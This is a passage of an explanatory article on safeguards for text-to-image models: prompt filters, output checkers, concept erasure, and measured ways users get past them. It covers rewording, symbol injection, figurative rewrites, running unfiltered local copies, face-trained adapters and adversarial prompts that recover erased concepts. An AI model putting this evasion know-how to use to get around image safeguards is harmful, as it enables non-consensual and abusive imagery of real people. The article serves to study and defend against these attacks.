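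When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it can try to repair it by searching for tokens whose removal would raise the safety score above 0.8 while keeping the encoded prompt reasonably similar to the original. The user then gets an image instead of a refusal, but this is less certain to prevent unsafe images. On the I2P sexual prompts, NudeNet detected 83 percent less nudity in images made from the repaired prompts than in the unprotected model's images. The safety check added 0.04 seconds to a generation time of 65 seconds, according to the paper's timings. With repairs, the average rose to 77 seconds.

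### Asking a language model

A language model can detect when a medical prompt is about training doctors, or when a request is harmful despite containing no suspicious words. But this check takes longer, and the quality of the decision depends on the model.

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a language model with checks that need less computation. The system first applies a word list and compares the prompt with a set of unsafe phrases. Next it looks for elements that are offensive only in combination, such as pole dancing in a parliament. It also analyses the grammar to find prohibitions, which image models often ignore. The language model rewrites only the prompts that at least one of these checks flags.

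One test set that suits the medical example well has 452 prompts, including health warnings, legal notices and history lessons that contain sensitive words. With three of the four language models that Zhao and colleagues tried, the system wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of the harmless prompts. With the smallest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, it missed about a third of the harmful ones. The researchers built this test set themselves, so the system may do worse on other people's prompts.

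A second set of 412 prompts dealt with behaviour in places such as memorials and mosques. In one set-up, the full system wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of the harmless prompts and missed 11.2 percent of the harmful ones. When the language model rewrote every prompt without any checks, it missed no harmful prompts but also altered every harmless one. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

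Running a fast filter first and using a language model to recheck only the prompts it blocks saves a lot of computing. At 0.383 seconds per prompt, the language model in Liu and colleagues' test would need more than ten hours to check 100,000 prompts one after another. It would need only about 13 minutes to check the roughly 2,100 prompts that the 2 percent filter blocked. If it correctly cleared nine tenths of the harmless prompts, about 200 false blocks would remain. But it could not catch any harmful prompt that the first filter had let through.

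Filters that use language models still block some harmless prompts. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial image generators on 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which had a language-model filter for prompts and a second filter for images, refused 18.5 percent of the harmless prompts and 57.2 percent of the harmful ones when used through its API. In ChatGPT, the same model refused 51.7 percent of the harmless prompts and 76.3 percent of the harmful ones, possibly because OpenAI applied a stricter policy there.

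These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept only harmless prompts that another AI model tended to refuse. But they show how poorly a system can distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. For illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless prompts and 67 percent of the harmful ones. It refused a video-game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a realistic version of the same subject.

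Rewriting a prompt avoids a refusal, but the user may get a picture of something else. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmless prompts to sound less risky, people judged that it had kept the meaning of 66 percent of those about sexual topics and 44 percent of those about illegal activities. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes a recent open model, proposes that a good rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone, and also presents its own rewriter as a first line of moderation. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this standard is hard to meet on sensitive subjects, though they come from an older language model.

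A rewriter can also look at the picture before deciding whether to change the prompt. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model that reads both text and images checks the prompt and the resulting picture, and changes the prompt only if the picture is unsafe. This would leave the medical prompt unchanged if its picture were harmless, but the service has to generate at least one image first.

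### Removing the unsafe part of the encoding

SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the unwanted content in the encoded prompt but never refuses a prompt. The model then generates an image from the changed encoding.

The operator gives SAFREE a list of unwanted concepts, and the text encoder turns each one into a vector. These vectors span a subspace, which contains every mixture of the listed concepts. SAFREE then removes the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how far the average of the remaining tokens lies from the subspace. If removing "wounds" leaves the prompt further from violence than removing other words does, then "wounds" was bringing the prompt closer to it. SAFREE flags a token when the distance after removing it is more than 1 percent above the average for the other tokens. Because the comparison is relative, SAFREE can flag tokens even in a harmless prompt.

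For each flagged token, SAFREE removes the part of the vector that lies in the unwanted subspace. With a single concept c, whose vector has length 1, and a token p, the rule is:

new vector = p − (c · p) × c

The dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which gives the length of the part of p that points along c.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for hospitals and the second for blood. The vector for "violence" is (0.6, 0.8), since texts about violence often mention hospitals as well. The vector for "wounds" in the medical prompt is (1.0, 0.5). Then c · p is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the new vector is (1.0, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). The new vector has no component in the direction of "violence", but its hospital number has also fallen from 1.0 to 0.4.

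A second projection replaces this result with the nearest mixture of vectors derived from the user's prompt. This keeps the encoding in a form the image model can handle, but it can bring back a little of what the first projection removed.

SAFREE uses the edited encoding for only some of the denoising steps. A formula sets the number of steps, which is between five and nine with the published settings and is higher when the edit has changed the prompt a lot. During those steps, SAFREE also weakens some broad features inside the denoising network.

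If the list includes violence, the medical students would probably get their picture, but perhaps without visible wounds, which would defeat its purpose. If the list includes only nudity, the picture should be closer to what they asked for.

When its list targeted nudity, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate on I2P from 17.8 to 3.4 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Harmless images matched their captions almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 31.1, down from 31.3. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on I2P's sexual prompts, 92.2 percent of the images were safe with SAFREE and 92.7 percent with their own rewriting system, so neither had a clear advantage. Results on prompts designed to defeat safeguards are less consistent. Yoon and colleagues report a success rate of 11 percent for attacks from Ring-A-Bell, whereas Choi and colleagues measured 51 percent with a different selection of prompts.

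The projection may matter less than finding the right tokens. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with blank ones, the CLIP score was still 30.9. Attacks from MMA-Diffusion succeeded less often than with the full method (51 percent compared with 59), but attacks from P4D succeeded more often. An image took 9.9 seconds with SAFREE, compared with 6.8 seconds for models with a safeguard in their weights, which need no extra work during generation.

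### Checking the picture instead

The output checker that came with Stable Diffusion ignores the prompt and uses CLIP to encode the finished image as a vector. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code that the checker compares this vector with 17 fixed ones, each of which stands for an unwanted concept and has its own similarity threshold. If the similarity to any of them exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

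The developers had published these concepts only as lists of numbers, but Rando and colleagues recovered the words behind them and found that all 17 were about sexual content. Three further concepts describe children. When an image resembles one of those, the checker becomes stricter by lowering the other thresholds. The checker has no concept for violence or blood, so it passes violent images, even those that show children, and would also pass the medical picture, however bloody.

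This checker also makes strange mistakes. It blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. Pictures of Trump happened to lie close to one of the unwanted concepts in CLIP's encoding. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the checker withheld images for 2 percent of Cheng and colleagues' harmless prompts and only 3 percent of their harmful ones. Even for harmful sexual prompts, it withheld images only 16.5 percent of the time.

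Some harms are visible mainly in the image and others mainly in the prompt. FLUX1.1 Pro, a hosted model that relied on an image checker, refused 97 percent of the harmful prompts about violence in Cheng and colleagues' test but only 10 percent of those about individuals' private information. DALL-E 3, which filtered both text and images, refused 54 and 55 percent of the same two groups of prompts, respectively, when called through its API. An invented identity document looks much the same whether or not its details belong to a real person, so an image checker needs the prompt to tell the difference. Some newer open-weight releases include both kinds of filter. The files for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, for example, include input and output filters for explicit content and material that infringes intellectual property.

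### What the prompt doesn't contain

A filter that reads only text cannot inspect an uploaded photograph, and the written instruction that comes with it may be too short or ordinary to block. The filter would have to inspect the upload as well, or the model would have to resist the edit. Black Forest Labs (2026) gives its models extra training partly to make them resist such edits.

A prompt also doesn't show who somebody is or whether they have consented. A word list can include the names of celebrities but not of every private person. Even a filter that identified the person correctly could not determine consent, because the same words can describe a picture that an adult model commissioned and one that a stranger is making without her knowledge.

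Adapters cause a further problem because they change how the image model interprets words. Someone who trains an adapter on photographs of one person can link that face to an invented word, which won't appear in a word list or in a language model's training data. Filters such as Latent Guard and SafeGuider were trained to interpret encoded prompts before the adapter existed, so a vector they classify as harmless may now produce a recognisable person.

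## How do users get past prompt blocks?

A user can reword a request until it passes the filter, run a copy of the model that has no filter, or add an adapter that teaches the model something new. A better filter helps only against rewording, which is usually the only option on a hosted service. Someone who has the model weights can do all three and rarely needs to reword a request.

### Why rewording works

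Rewording a prompt gets it past a filter when the new text no longer resembles the examples the filter's developers had in mind but still produces the same kind of picture. The filter gives the prompt a score or a yes-or-no answer, while the image model generates a picture from whatever meaning it extracts from the text.

Qi and colleagues divide evasion methods into two types. In vocabulary substitution, users replace the explicit term with an indirect or milder expression, and the sentence still reads naturally. In symbol injection, users include strings that look harmless to a person but that the text encoder places close to harmful content.

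Symbol injection is possible because the encoder produces vectors for every string, including strings nobody would normally write. Two texts with similar vectors can lead to similar pictures even if they share no words, so a word list misses such prompts.

A filter that checks the encoded prompt is more likely to catch an attack. When Qi and colleagues compared encoded prompts, those with injected symbols differed most from harmless ones. Their filter, SafeGuider, let through at most 1.1 percent of symbol-injection attacks, but between 1.3 and 5.5 percent of word-substitution attacks. Natural-sounding substitutes are probably harder to catch because their encodings are closer to those of ordinary prompts. Attack success rates against commercial filters ranged from 2 to 99 percent.

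*Disciplined Diffusion* describes how a small rewording can get a prompt past a filter that compares it with a list of concepts. If the similarity threshold is 0.80 and a prompt scores 0.82, the rewording has to lower the score by only a little more than 0.02, and the picture may hardly change. Every block or pass also helps the user by revealing something about where the threshold lies.

### Five evasion methods against five filters

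Zhang and colleagues measured how well reworded prompts get past different filters. They took 700 prompts from their T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark, 50 from each of its 14 risk categories, and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then applied five published evasion methods. Two search automatically for made-up words, and three use a language model to rewrite the prompt. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the filter and could only submit prompts and look at the results, like a user of a hosted service.

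The benchmark makes two images per prompt and counts the prompt as successful if at least one shows the risky content. The table gives the average success rate over the 14 categories.

| Filter | Ordinary risky prompts | Least effective evasion method | Most effective evasion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| Text classifier | 19% | 23% | 52% |
| Image checker for sexual content | 67% | 71% | 79% |
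| Q16 image checker | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| All four together | 0% | 3% | 25% |

The keyword list was initially the best single filter, letting through 2 percent of the prompts, but it then let through almost two thirds. The initial figure made the list look more effective than it was, because Zhang and colleagues built the list from the benchmark's own prompts.

Prompts that used made-up words got past the keyword list 64 percent of the time. They got past the text classifier only 23 percent of the time, barely above the rate for ordinary prompts, because the classifier could still detect the harmful meaning in the encoded text. The classifier did worst against prompts in which a language model described the forbidden content figuratively. Combining the two filters helps because they fail on different prompts. Four of the five methods got no more than 9 percent of prompts past all four filters.

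The figurative method was the exception, with an average success rate of 25 percent, though the rate varied widely by category. It succeeded with 48 percent of explicit sexual prompts and 60 percent of borderline ones, but only 6 percent of those about blood. These figures are rough because each category had only 50 prompts. Figurative wording also raised the success rate of explicit prompts against the image checker for sexual content from 14 to 58 percent, even though that checker does not process the prompt. This is probably because a reworded prompt produces a somewhat different picture, which is harder for the checker to recognise.

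These results don't show how often the combined filters block harmless prompts, because all 700 prompts were risky. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) found that the same text classifier wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless prompts. Adding three more filters can only increase the number of false blocks.

### Harmless words, harmful pictures

Some harmful prompts get past filters without any rewording. *TIDIER* (2026), which proposes a defence against hateful images, points out that two concepts can be harmless separately but harmful together. A filter that scores concepts one at a time before the image is generated misses these harmful combinations. Safeguards that steer the image away from a single unwanted concept have the same problem.

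Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected many cases of this kind in *Going PLACES*. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where students and other participants submitted more than 26,000 images they considered harmful. One participant objected to a picture of people entering a temple in sandals. Neither "temple" nor "sandals" belongs on a list of forbidden words, and a developer who doesn't know the custom would have no reason to look for the combination.

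The problem may grow as image models improve. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) argues that a model that follows complex instructions more accurately is also more likely to combine several permitted concepts into a harmful scene. Zhang and colleagues' results offer some support. HiDream, the most capable of the eight models they tested, produced risky images for 90 percent of the full benchmark's prompts, compared with 79 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The gap was wider, at 80 percent compared with 53, for scenes of illegal trade, which depend on how people and objects relate to each other.

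However, PixArt, one of the weaker models, reached 89 percent on the same scenes. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which had the highest average and one of the next-highest, also had an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues had used them to select the prompts and discarded those that didn't work.

### Languages and dialects

Developers train and test filters mostly in English. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets* (2025) found that 98.4 percent of the prompts in the safety datasets it examined were in English, so there is little evidence about how filters perform in other languages.

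Many participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study mixed English with a local language, as they would in conversation. The researchers ran these prompts and their English translations through two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39 percent had passed in their original form. For Perspective API, the figure was 25 percent.

The filters also made the opposite mistake. One filter flagged a prompt for a man holding a rope only when the word for rope wasn't in English. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, mixing languages made the filters less consistent but hardly more lenient overall. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5 percent of the English prompts and 4.9 percent of the mixed-language ones, while Perspective API flagged 20.9 and 20.6 percent. Someone trying to evade a filter still benefits, because they can keep whichever version passes.

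Kim and colleagues found a similar inconsistency within English. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects and compared the decisions of three filters.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught, standard American English | Largest change in a dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source text classifier | 71.6% | 16.5 points higher (African American English) |
| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 15.1 points higher (African American English) |
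| OpenAI Moderation | 30.0% | 4.6 points lower (Jamaican English) |

The first two filters caught more harmful prompts in most dialects, but the open-source classifier also blocked far more harmless ones, 44 percent in Chicano English compared with 16 percent in standard English. Random typing errors that changed the encoded prompt by the same amount had almost no effect on how many harmless prompts it blocked, so the classifier was reacting to features of the dialect.

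Without a safeguard, however, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced pictures with nearly the same average harmfulness scores for every dialect. This is good evidence that a filter and an image model can respond to different features of the same text, although the prompts came from a language model and no native speakers checked them.

Adding dialect prompts to a classifier's training data can narrow the gap in false-block rates between dialects and standard English. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on standard English, the gap averaged 11 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up just 1 percent of the training data, the average gap fell to about 0.1 points. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the improvement would probably be smaller with real users.

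A filter that reads only English can miss unsafe prompts in other languages, but this matters only if the image model understands those languages. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested unsafe prompts translated into Chinese on two diffusion models and five multimodal language models, which understand text and generate images. The diffusion models produced no unsafe images because they couldn't follow the prompts and drew damaged or unrelated pictures instead. The multimodal models understood Chinese and could produce unsafe images from the prompts.

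### Running a copy without the filter

Prompt filters and output checkers run separately from the image model, and the user chooses the negative prompt. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can therefore bypass all three controls, however accurate the filters are.

Having no filter makes more difference than any evasion method Zhang and colleagues tested. The most effective method got 25 percent of prompts past all four filters, while ordinary prompts from the full benchmark succeeded 79 percent of the time without a filter.

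A filter included in the download does little to stop someone determined to make the images it is meant to block, but it can still protect people who keep the default settings from images they didn't want. That is a reason for developers to include one and leave it on by default.

Some tools have no prompt to filter. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe nearly 200 programs that make fake nude images of real people, many of them based on face-swapping models that predate Stable Diffusion. The user supplies only a photograph. Ding and Suresh concluded that keyword blocking and tests with adversarial prompts, both safeguards in a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, don't apply to these tools because they assume that the user types a request.

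Prompt filters make sense when a responsible operator wants to stop a malicious user, but developers who build tools to create non-consensual images have no reason to install them.

### Teaching the model a real person's face

An adapter can add a private person's face to a model under an invented word that a prompt filter is not set to block. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how common models of real people had become on Civitai by counting every model whose creator had tagged it "Celebrity", a tag used almost exclusively for realistic images of identifiable people. The count runs from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024.

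| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Total downloads | 14.9 million |
| Share tagged as LoRA adapters | 80% |
| Accounts that had uploaded at least one | 2,804 |
| Uploads by the most active account | 975 |

Some creators said they had trained an adapter on as few as 20 images, fewer than many people have on a public social media account. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from model descriptions and online guides and didn't train any adapters themselves.

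Most users don't need to train anything because they can download models that others have uploaded. Fewer than 3,000 accounts uploaded all of these models, and each model had about 430 downloads on average.

The "Celebrity" tag is sometimes misleading. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues took a closer look at 2,083 Stable Diffusion and Flux models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96 percent depicted women.

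It is harder to tell how many of these models people used to make sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent "nude", though some may have avoided explicit labels because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Users can also make either an ordinary portrait or an abusive image with an adapter that has learned only a face, depending on the prompt and the model they add it to.

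Download figures are a rough measure of use because one person can download the same file several times, or download it once and make thousands of images. They also leave out adapters that people trained and shared privately. The number of models grew rapidly, with almost 2,400 added in December 2024 alone. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux adapters in the researchers' Civitai sample depicted real people.

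### What a hosted service can still do

Getting past a prompt block often takes many tries. The operator of a hosted service can log these attempts and close the account of somebody who keeps submitting variants of a blocked request.

An operator can also fix a weakness for all its users at once. In June 2026, OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT after the security company Mindgard reported a way to get violent and sexualised images, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Mindgard's researchers said they then found other ways around the new safeguards. If the same weakness had been in an open-weight model, a fixed version would have reached only the people who chose to download it.

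Hosted filters are still far from secure. Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that in October 2026 researchers got past OpenAI's and Google's safeguards against nude images. Some services also block too little to begin with. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated their tests of fake election images on six generators and found real improvement at only one company.

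The table shows which controls restrict each kind of user. "Partly" means that a control stops some attempts, but a persistent user can often get past it.

| Control | Default user | User who rewords prompts on a hosted service | Local user | User who retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Yes, if the service or software includes one | Partly | No | No |
| Negative prompt or edited encoding | Yes, if the service or software applies one | Partly | No | No |
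| Output checker | Yes, if the service or software includes one | Partly | No | No |
| Safeguard in the weights | Yes | Partly | Partly | Only until retraining undoes it |
| Logging and account closure | Yes, on a hosted service | Yes, if the operator detects the attempts | No | No |

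## Can a safeguard be built into the weights?

A developer can build a safeguard into the weights by leaving unwanted pictures out of the training data or by editing the finished model. The safeguard also works in downloaded copies because it doesn't depend on a filter or negative prompt that users can switch off. But further training can bring the unwanted content back. In many edited models, 200 training steps on harmless pictures undo much of the protection.

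### Leaving pictures out of the training data

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned web images, after filtering out explicit ones. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the training took 150,000 GPU-hours. They ran the 4,703 I2P prompts through two versions of the model and counted the images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796, and version 2.0 still produced 417. Users also complained about image quality, but training is so expensive that it is hard to test whether the filtering was responsible.

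Filtering billions of images requires automatic classifiers, which miss some unwanted images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of image links used to train models, included links to CSAM. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of the images. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old list.

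Developers now describe more elaborate precautions. In the model card for FLUX.2 dev, Black Forest Labs says it filtered sexual content out of the training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to filter out known CSAM. It says it then trained the model further to suppress abusive content and had outside testers try to produce CSAM and NCII before release. Filters for known CSAM compare files with a database of images that investigators have already identified, so they miss new ones.

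Even a perfectly filtered dataset doesn't guarantee a safe model, because image generators combine things they have learned separately. A model that has learned what astronauts and jungles look like from separate pictures can draw an astronaut in a jungle. Likewise, it can still draw a harmful scene after developers remove every picture of that scene, if the scene's elements remain in other pictures. For this reason, the child-protection charity Thorn advises developers to keep adult sexual content out of training data that includes children.

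The same reasoning applies to NCII. A general-purpose model has to be able to draw faces, so the developer can only leave nudity out of the training data. Someone else can then add it back with further training. Pan, Gao and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that training on harmful images can make a model unsafe again even if its developer cleaned the original data.

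### How ESD writes negative guidance into the weights

Retraining a large model every time someone finds a problem would be too expensive, so concept erasure edits the weights of the trained model. Gandikota and colleagues proposed one of the first methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the unwanted concept, not images of it.

ESD starts from the probabilities that the original model gives to different images. Let P(x) be the probability of image x, and P(c|x) the chance that x shows the unwanted concept c. ESD aims for a new model in which the probability of each image is proportional to

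P(x) / P(c|x)^h

where h sets the strength. Images that probably show the concept become less likely relative to the rest.

Bayes' rule says that P(c|x) = P(x|c) × P(c) / P(x). The next step is to take logarithms and ask how each term changes as the image changes slightly, which is its gradient. P(c) doesn't depend on the image, so it drops out:

gradient of log P(x) − h × [gradient of log P(x|c) − gradient of log P(x)]

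A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to such a gradient, with the sign reversed. The prediction with an empty prompt corresponds to P(x), and the one with the concept's name corresponds to P(x|c). Substituting them gives the prediction that the new model should make when a prompt names the concept:

target = e(empty) − h × [e(concept) − e(empty)]

This is the ordinary guidance formula with the scale s replaced by −h. ESD therefore trains the model to produce in one prediction what negative guidance would otherwise calculate during generation.

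Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. In each step, the trainable copy generates a half-finished picture of the concept. The frozen copy makes two predictions for that picture, one with the concept's name as the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software combines them into a target. The software then adjusts the trainable copy so that its own prediction moves closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each concept.

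In the beach example, the prediction was (0.1, 0.2) for an empty prompt and (0.2, 0.9) for "umbrella", where the second number stands for the umbrella. With h = 1, the target is (0.0, −0.5), so asking the erased model for an umbrella now pushes the image away from umbrellas. Ordinary guidance strengthens that push. At a scale of 7.5, the umbrella part becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.7) = −5.05, if training hasn't changed the prediction for an empty prompt.

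Unlike a negative prompt, ESD should leave a picture alone if the prompt has nothing to do with the erased concept. How well it does this depends on which weights it changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture. It removes an artist's style mainly when the prompt names the artist. Another version, ESD-u, changes the other layers and acts regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing nudity, which often appears without being requested. When they used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed aspects of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

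ESD may also share the weaknesses of negative guidance, which it uses as its training target. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that this target is why ESD struggles to remove something as common as nudity. Distillation could add a further problem because it changes the difference between e(concept) and e(empty), which Ziv and Sharif argue distorts the direction in which ESD pushes the model. Many later erasure methods use the same target.

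### Editing the attention layers directly

Unified concept editing (UCE) changes the weights with a single calculation. In a cross-attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by two tables of weights. One result, the key, determines which parts of the picture the token affects, and the other, the value, determines what the token adds there. UCE rewrites both tables so that an unwanted term, such as a celebrity's name, gives the same results as a harmless one, such as "a person".

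For a table W, the method looks for the version that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over erased words of |W × c − v|² + sum over protected words of |W × p − W(old) × p|²

Here c is the vector of an erased word, v is the result it should give, and p is the vector of a word whose result should stay the same. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes this as a least-squares problem, the kind used to fit a line through points. It has an exact solution, so no training is necessary.

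A simplified case shows why such edits affect related words. Suppose there is one erased word, its vector has length 1, and there are no protected words. The smallest change that gives the right result for c then shifts the result for any other word p by

(c · p) × [v − W(old) × c]

The bracket is the shift for the erased word, and c · p measures how similar another word is to it. If the erased word is "umbrella" and "parasol" has a similarity of 0.8 to it, the result for "parasol" shifts 80 percent as far. If "beach" has a similarity of 0.1, its result shifts 10 percent as far. The list of protected words counteracts this shift only for the words on it. UCE's developers used ChatGPT to help choose those words.

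MACE (mass concept erasure) is designed to remove many concepts at once. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so when a celebrity's name follows "a portrait of", the vector for "portrait" also contains traces of the celebrity. MACE edits the attention layers to remove those traces from the surrounding words, then trains LoRA adapters to weaken the model's attention to the concept itself. RECE repeats UCE's calculation several times. After each round, it finds the vector that would still produce the concept and erases that too.

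### What else disappears

Several studies found that erasure damages content it should preserve. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD can disturb the layout and meaning of images unrelated to the erased concept, and *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring how concepts relate. Research cited by Choi and colleagues found that UCE and RECE can also lower image quality.

*Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) found that erasing a concept also suppresses harmless things that usually appear with it. For example, erasing umbrellas might remove some deckchairs. Standard quality scores don't reveal this, because a model can draw convincing pictures on average and still fail at the few subjects closest to the one its developer erased. If the developer erased nudity, those subjects might include swimwear or medical illustration, so the developer should test them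 separately.

### Adding a negative prompt to an erased model

Shin and colleagues, in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested whether combining an erased model with a negative prompt gives better protection. They used DUO, an erasure method that trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe images, to make four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then added either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, both of which need a list of unwanted terms.

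The table gives attack success rates in percent for 95 adversarial nudity prompts. The last two columns show the rates with the researchers' fix, which replaces the list of terms with a learned vector.

| Erasure | Erased model alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned vector | SAFREE, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
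| Strong | 7 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate | 28 | 28 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| Light | 56 | 52 | 43 | 6 | 5 |

With the ordinary word lists, most of the changes were small, and SAFREE made two of the four versions less safe. For violence, Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the rate in the lightly erased version from 81 to 42 percent. But the moderately erased version reached 39 percent without it while changing the pictures about as much, so the operator could have chosen stronger erasure instead.

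Negative guidance subtracts the model's prediction of unwanted content, so it works only if the word for that content still produces a clear prediction. Shin and colleagues explain that erasure breaks the link between the word and the content, which leaves little to subtract. The content remains in the model, however, and an adversarial prompt can make the model generate it without relying on that link.

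According to ESD's formula, the difference between e(negative) and e(empty) in a perfectly erased model is −h times what it was before erasure. Subtracting it would therefore push the picture *towards* the unwanted concept. This is only what the formula predicts, since real erasure is never perfect and Shin and colleagues used a different method. It is still a good reason to test the combination of erasure and negative prompts before relying on it.

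The proposed remedy starts with a set of unsafe images (77 for nudity) and searches for a vector that makes the erased model reproduce them. It then uses that vector as the negative prompt. The search took about 15 minutes per model on a home graphics card. The attack success rate fell to 6 percent or less in every version, although the pictures changed more. In the moderately erased version with Safe Latent Diffusion, their similarity to the original model's pictures fell from 0.74 to 0.63, where 1 means identical.

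The remedy requires unsafe images, so developers can't use it for content that is illegal for them to collect. It also finds its negative prompt with a method adapted from an attack. The vector that suppresses unsafe content as a negative prompt will produce that content if someone uses it as an ordinary prompt.

### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer models can draw legible text on signs and clothing, including insults and slurs. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues changed the weights to prevent such offensive text, because people who run a model locally can bypass a filter.

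Filters also performed unevenly when running. The researchers used software to extract the text from each picture, then ran a toxic-language classifier on that text. This caught 91 percent of the offensive pictures from FLUX but only 50 percent of those from Stable Diffusion XL. Image models often misspell words, and a small error can make the classifier miss a slur that a person would still recognise. The output checker supplied with Stable Diffusion caught 27 to 46 percent.

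To change the weights, Kumar and colleagues made pairs of pictures that were identical except for one word, offensive in one picture and harmless in the other. They trained the model to draw the harmless version when the prompt asked for the offensive one. The training changed only the few attention layers that draw text. When they changed all the attention layers of the same type in Stable Diffusion 3, the effect on offensive words was much weaker. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, has 437 offensive words, and they kept 100 of them out of the training to test the method on new ones.

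They measured the result by counting how many letters someone would have to change to turn the text in the picture into the requested word. For Stable Diffusion 3, the average rose from 1.8 to 5.5 for offensive words, but also from 2.3 to 4.3 for harmless ones. People noticed the damage too:

| Words in the picture | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 79% | 27% |
| Offensive, misspelled in the prompt | 76% | 11% |
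| Harmless | 83% | 55% |

The method hides most offensive words, but it also makes about a third of the previously readable harmless words unreadable. A designer making posters would probably choose the original model.

### Prompts that bring an erased concept back

Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as a permanent change that even someone with the weights could not get around. Later research has not supported this. Choi and colleagues' comparison showed that prewritten adversarial prompts recover nudity from models after erasure. Prompts tailored to a specific model work much better.

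Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack on ESD in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. Prewritten prompts from MMA-Diffusion succeeded 26 percent of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's weights to improve each prompt step by step, succeeded 83 percent of the time.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a countermeasure called AdvUnlearn. During erasure, it searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them as well. In Li and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn lowered the two rates to 2 and 25 percent.

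*Unlearn in Context* (2026) distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw the concept. A steered model can still draw the concept, and a differently worded prompt may get it to do so. ESD trains the model to steer away. ConceptPrune goes further and sets the neurons associated with a concept to zero. It had the lowest attack success rates for nudity in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), well below those of ESD and UCE.

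An erased concept can reappear without any attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that a prompt that produces a safe image with one random seed may produce the erased concept with another. A developer who generates only one image per prompt could easily miss failures that users who generate dozens will sometimes see.

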